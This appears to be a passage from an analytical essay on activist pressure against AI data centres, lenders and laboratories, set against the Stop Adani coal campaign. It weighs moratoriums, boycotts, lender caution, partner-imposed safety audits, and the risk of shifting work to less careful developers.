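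Electric utilities, like the rail company Aurizon, often have a legal duty to serve customers in their area, so they are poor targets for a moral appeal. They can still be slow to connect new customers. Texas's grid operator has requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Intelligize's *Data Centers Getting Easier to Finance, Harder to Build*. SpaceXAI avoided the wait by supplying itself, much as Adani did to avoid the train companies. It put dozens of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre in Memphis. The civil rights organisation NAACP and environmental groups sued, and on 6 May 2026 they asked a judge to stop the turbines until SpaceXAI had permits and pollution controls (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026)). Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop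 the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* calls the plant illegal, but Earthjustice is one of the organisations representing the NAACP.

Campaigners against data centres have a large advantage over Stop Adani in local support. The coal towns near Carmichael mostly wanted the mine and resented outsiders who opposed it. In polling by the news site Heatmap, Americans were about evenly split in August 2025 on whether they would welcome a data centre nearby. A year later, 75% were opposed and 15% were in favour. Intelligize reports that more than 500 counties and municipalities have blocked or restricted data centres, mostly in 2026.

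The disadvantage is that a laboratory can use a different data centre, whereas Adani could not move its coal. A US$16 billion campus costs about 2% of what the biggest cloud companies together expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Bankers told Reuters that they were leaning towards states that welcome data centres, so some of the blocked computing capacity will presumably be built elsewhere.

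### What campaigners have tried

Opposition to data centres is now a national movement in the United States. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 48 projects worth US$156 billion that local opponents blocked or stalled in 2025. For the first quarter of 2026 it counted at least 75, worth about US$130 billion. Reuters said these projects had "faced" opposition, while Intelligize called them "disrupted". "Faced" is the safer word, because a project can face opposition and still go ahead on time.

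On 11 June 2026 more than 500 groups asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of new data centres (Common Dreams, *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*, 2026). In July New York became the first state to stop issuing permits for large data centres. Its moratorium covers those that need 20 megawatts or more, while state agencies study the effects (Torys, *Approaching US data centers in a new political environment*, 2026). In Europe, more than 100 organisations from 15 countries called for a similar pause and planned protests for 6 and 7 November (TechRadar, *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition*, 2026).

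Climate groups supply much of the experience in local campaigns against data centres. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, writes that the climate movement is finding new energy in these campaigns while climate policy stalls. The groups complain mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, and less about jobs and the wider effects of AI. A developer can answer many of those complaints by paying for its own power and using less water. The British government has already asked data-centre companies to pay for their own energy and meet environmental standards. These changes would help local residents but would not make the models trained in the data centres any safer.

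Hardly anyone has pressed data-centre lenders as Market Forces pressed Carmichael's. BankTrack's *Our campaigns* lists work on coal, plastics, the meat company JBS and an East African oil pipeline. Biofuelwatch's *Biofuels a disaster in the making* shows that when 78 organisations wrote to data-centre operators and investors in May 2026, they asked them not to work with Drax, a British power company that burns wood. That campaign targeted the power station and treated the data centre as its enabler.

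AI safety groups have mostly pressed developers directly. The Midas Project, for example, aimed its first campaign at Cognition, a start-up that makes autonomous coding agents, and asked it to publish a safety policy based on testing. No AI safety group appears to have run a sustained campaign asking a chipmaker, cloud company, bank or insurer to stop working with a laboratory, and no such partner has publicly left one over safety. Because campaigners have put so little pressure on partners, the lack of withdrawals is only weak evidence that partners would resist it.

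Pressure over military work has achieved a little more. Google kept Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, despite staff protests. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* records that in September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain services for an Israeli military unit, after reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's staff had been protesting for months. The company kept its other Israeli military business, and The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon. The case shows that a cloud company can stop one customer from using its services for a particular purpose, but that the customer can quickly look for another provider.

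Consumers have boycotted OpenAI over military work too. On 27 February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump said he would direct federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI agreed its own deal with the Pentagon, "within hours" according to the boycott campaign QuitGPT (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

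*Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* gives three reasons for the boycott: OpenAI was losing market share, spent three dollars for every dollar it earned, and had customers who could switch in ten seconds. The leaked accounts for 2025 show spending of about $2.60 for every dollar earned, so the spending claim was only slightly exaggerated. The post said more than 700,000 people had joined the boycott. The campaign later estimated that 4 million had "taken action", a much looser description.

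Many of them seem to have switched to another laboratory's chatbot. In an Instagram poll by a student newspaper in London, two-thirds of those who left ChatGPT moved to Claude and 19% to Google's Gemini, according to Felix's *Is any AI safe from your boycott*. Such a poll is weak evidence about 4 million people, but the pattern is plausible. The boycott could reward the company that had refused the Pentagon's terms, but it was unlikely to reduce how much AI people used.

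### Lenders that hesitate for commercial reasons

In the autumn of 2026 lenders began to turn down data-centre debt, and a campaigner could easily mistake this for a success. Bloomberg interviewed more than 30 bankers, fund managers and private equity executives in October, and all of them said raising money had become much harder than a few months earlier. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) collects their reasons:

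- The Dutch bank ING was trying to sell US$500 million of data-centre loans, including US$25 million linked to Stargate, a project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.
- Ares Management, an investment firm, would not lend against AI chips because its chief executive did not know how fast they would lose value.
- KKR avoided remote data centres, which would be hard to reuse after the tenant left.
- A hedge fund rejected a deal because the tenant could walk away if construction ran more than three months late.

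None of these objections concerns dangerous models. Banks also limit how much they will lend to one borrower, and loans they had failed to sell on were counting towards those limits, according to EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*. Société Générale, SMBC and MUFG also became more cautious, according to 董. Société Générale had led a US$7.1 billion financing for the first Stargate site, ten years after it promised not to finance coal in the Galilee Basin.

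Developers can still borrow if they pay enough. At least 18 data-centre financings carried yields of 10% or more, but 董 reports that none of the loans on offer had been withdrawn because of price. This hurts developers more than laboratories. Five extra percentage points on US$16 billion of debt come to

US$16 billion × 5% = US$800 million a year

If a laboratory the size of Anthropic paid all of that through its rent, it would spend about 1.2% of its current revenue on it. A developer that needs a 12% return and must borrow at 11% keeps almost nothing. CoreWeave, with US$72 billion of liabilities, was in more serious trouble. In October investors put the chance that it would default on its obligations at more than 60%, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*.

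Trouble of this kind could even help a laboratory. A comment on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies and leave a surplus of cheap computing. When a developer goes bankrupt, its buildings and chips still exist, and somebody else can rent them.

Local protest affects lenders because it causes delay. One banker told Reuters that community concerns were part of the credit assessment. *Data Center Backlash Fogs Finance Picture For New Projects* (Goldberg, 2026) found that many lenders would not commit money until a developer could show that it would overcome local opposition. But *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) reported the same month that opposition was not slowing the biggest banks, though it was changing how they managed risk. Both accounts could be true if large banks kept lending but chose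 easier sites and required permits first.

Delay may therefore be the best tool that local campaigners have. Suppose that a developer has drawn US$8 billion at 11% when a lawsuit stops work for three months:

US$8 billion × 11% ÷ 4 = US$220 million

Under a contract like the one the hedge fund rejected, a slightly longer delay would also let the tenant leave. A small setback had a similar effect on Adani in 2015, when a lawsuit that barely changed the mine's legal position helped to end the company's relationship with two banks.

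### Leaving or setting conditions

Stop Adani asked nearly every company to leave the project because it wanted to stop the mine. Many people who worry about AI want laboratories to be more careful, so they may do better to ask partners to stay and set conditions. A partner could require independent audits, prompt reports of serious incidents or tests by outside evaluators before each release.

A laboratory stops for lack of a supplier only if every supplier refuses to serve it, but it may accept a condition set by a single supplier if accepting costs less than moving to another. Suppose that audits and incident reports cost a laboratory US$100 million a year, and that moving a US$10 billion contract would raise its price by 5%, or US$500 million. The laboratory would accept the audits and reports even if seven other cloud companies were willing to take its business. A supplier that sets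 conditions also keeps its income, so it has less reason to refuse campaigners than one asked to drop the laboratory.

The same calculation limits what partners can demand. At Anthropic's current rate of growth, a rule that delayed a new model by three months might cost the company billions, and it would do better to change suppliers. So a single partner can probably secure audits and reports, but not a pause. Most of the large suppliers would have to demand a pause together, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on terms for their customers.

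The partners also differ in how well they could enforce a condition:

- Lenders already do this kind of work. JPMorgan's Kevin Curtin told Reuters that builders must prove they are meeting the loan's terms before they draw each instalment. In June 2026 Equator Principles (2026) published guidance for data centres, under the environmental and social standards that HSBC cited against the Abbot Point port. But the borrower is usually the developer, which has no control over the tenant's models. A lender would have to insist on a clause in the lease.
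- Cloud companies have the closest view of a laboratory's computing and can switch it off. They are also competitors, and a laboratory would be right not to show them its secrets. An independent auditor could do the checking and report only whether the laboratory had passed.
- Insurers can charge less to a client that passes an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in 2025, combines audits of AI agents with insurance for them. A laboratory with over US$100 billion in cash may prefer to carry its own risk, but its business customers are less able to.
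- Business customers can put incident reporting into their contracts, and they have the advantage that many can leave at short notice.

Large customers and insurers look like the most practical partners to start with. They lose little by asking about serious failures, which they would want to know about even if no campaigner had contacted them.

A condition has little effect unless the partner is willing to act on a breach. Siemens secured a right to leave Carmichael if Adani broke its environmental obligations, but never used it. Amazon would find it expensive to cut off a laboratory that it partly owns. A laboratory's voluntary promises are weaker still, because it can rewrite them. Anthropic has offered to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, but according to thezvi it won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does. An audit can also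 become a formality if the laboratory chooses the auditor and the questions.

### Whether pressure helps less careful developers

If a campaign takes suppliers or customers from a careful laboratory, a less careful one may get them. With coal, replacement by another mine usually reduces the benefit of a campaign. With AI it could make the campaign harmful. Suppose that each unit of work at the careful laboratory carries a risk of 1, and that the same work at its rival carries a risk of 2. For every unit the careful laboratory loses, the rival gains a share s. The total risk falls only if

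2 × s < 1

So a campaign does harm if more than half of the lost work moves to the rival. If 80% moves, the total risk rises by 0.6 for every unit of work that the careful laboratory loses. Nobody knows the real risks or the real value of s, the share that moves, but the Pentagon's rapid switch from Anthropic to OpenAI shows that s can be high for a single contract.

Campaigners could press the least careful developer first, although outsiders disagree about which that is, and public statements are a poor guide. For example, thezvi, who follows Anthropic closely, thinks the company's prospectus played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Campaigners could also ask for rules that cover every developer, like the French banks' decision to rule out the whole Galilee Basin instead of one mine. A condition set by Nvidia or Amazon would apply to several laboratories at once,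 though not to developers in China that use Chinese chips.

The effect of a campaign also depends on whether it reduces the total supply of computing power or only shifts it to a rival. If Amazon dropped Anthropic, a competitor could rent the same chips. Blocking a new data centre helps rivals less, because it leaves no chips for them to rent, unless the developer builds it in another state. Conditions such as audits avoid most of the problem, because a laboratory that accepts them keeps its suppliers. They would still favour a careless rival if they slowed a careful laboratory down or cost it a lot of money, which is another reason to begin with conditions that are quick and cheap to meet, and to ask the same of every laboratory.
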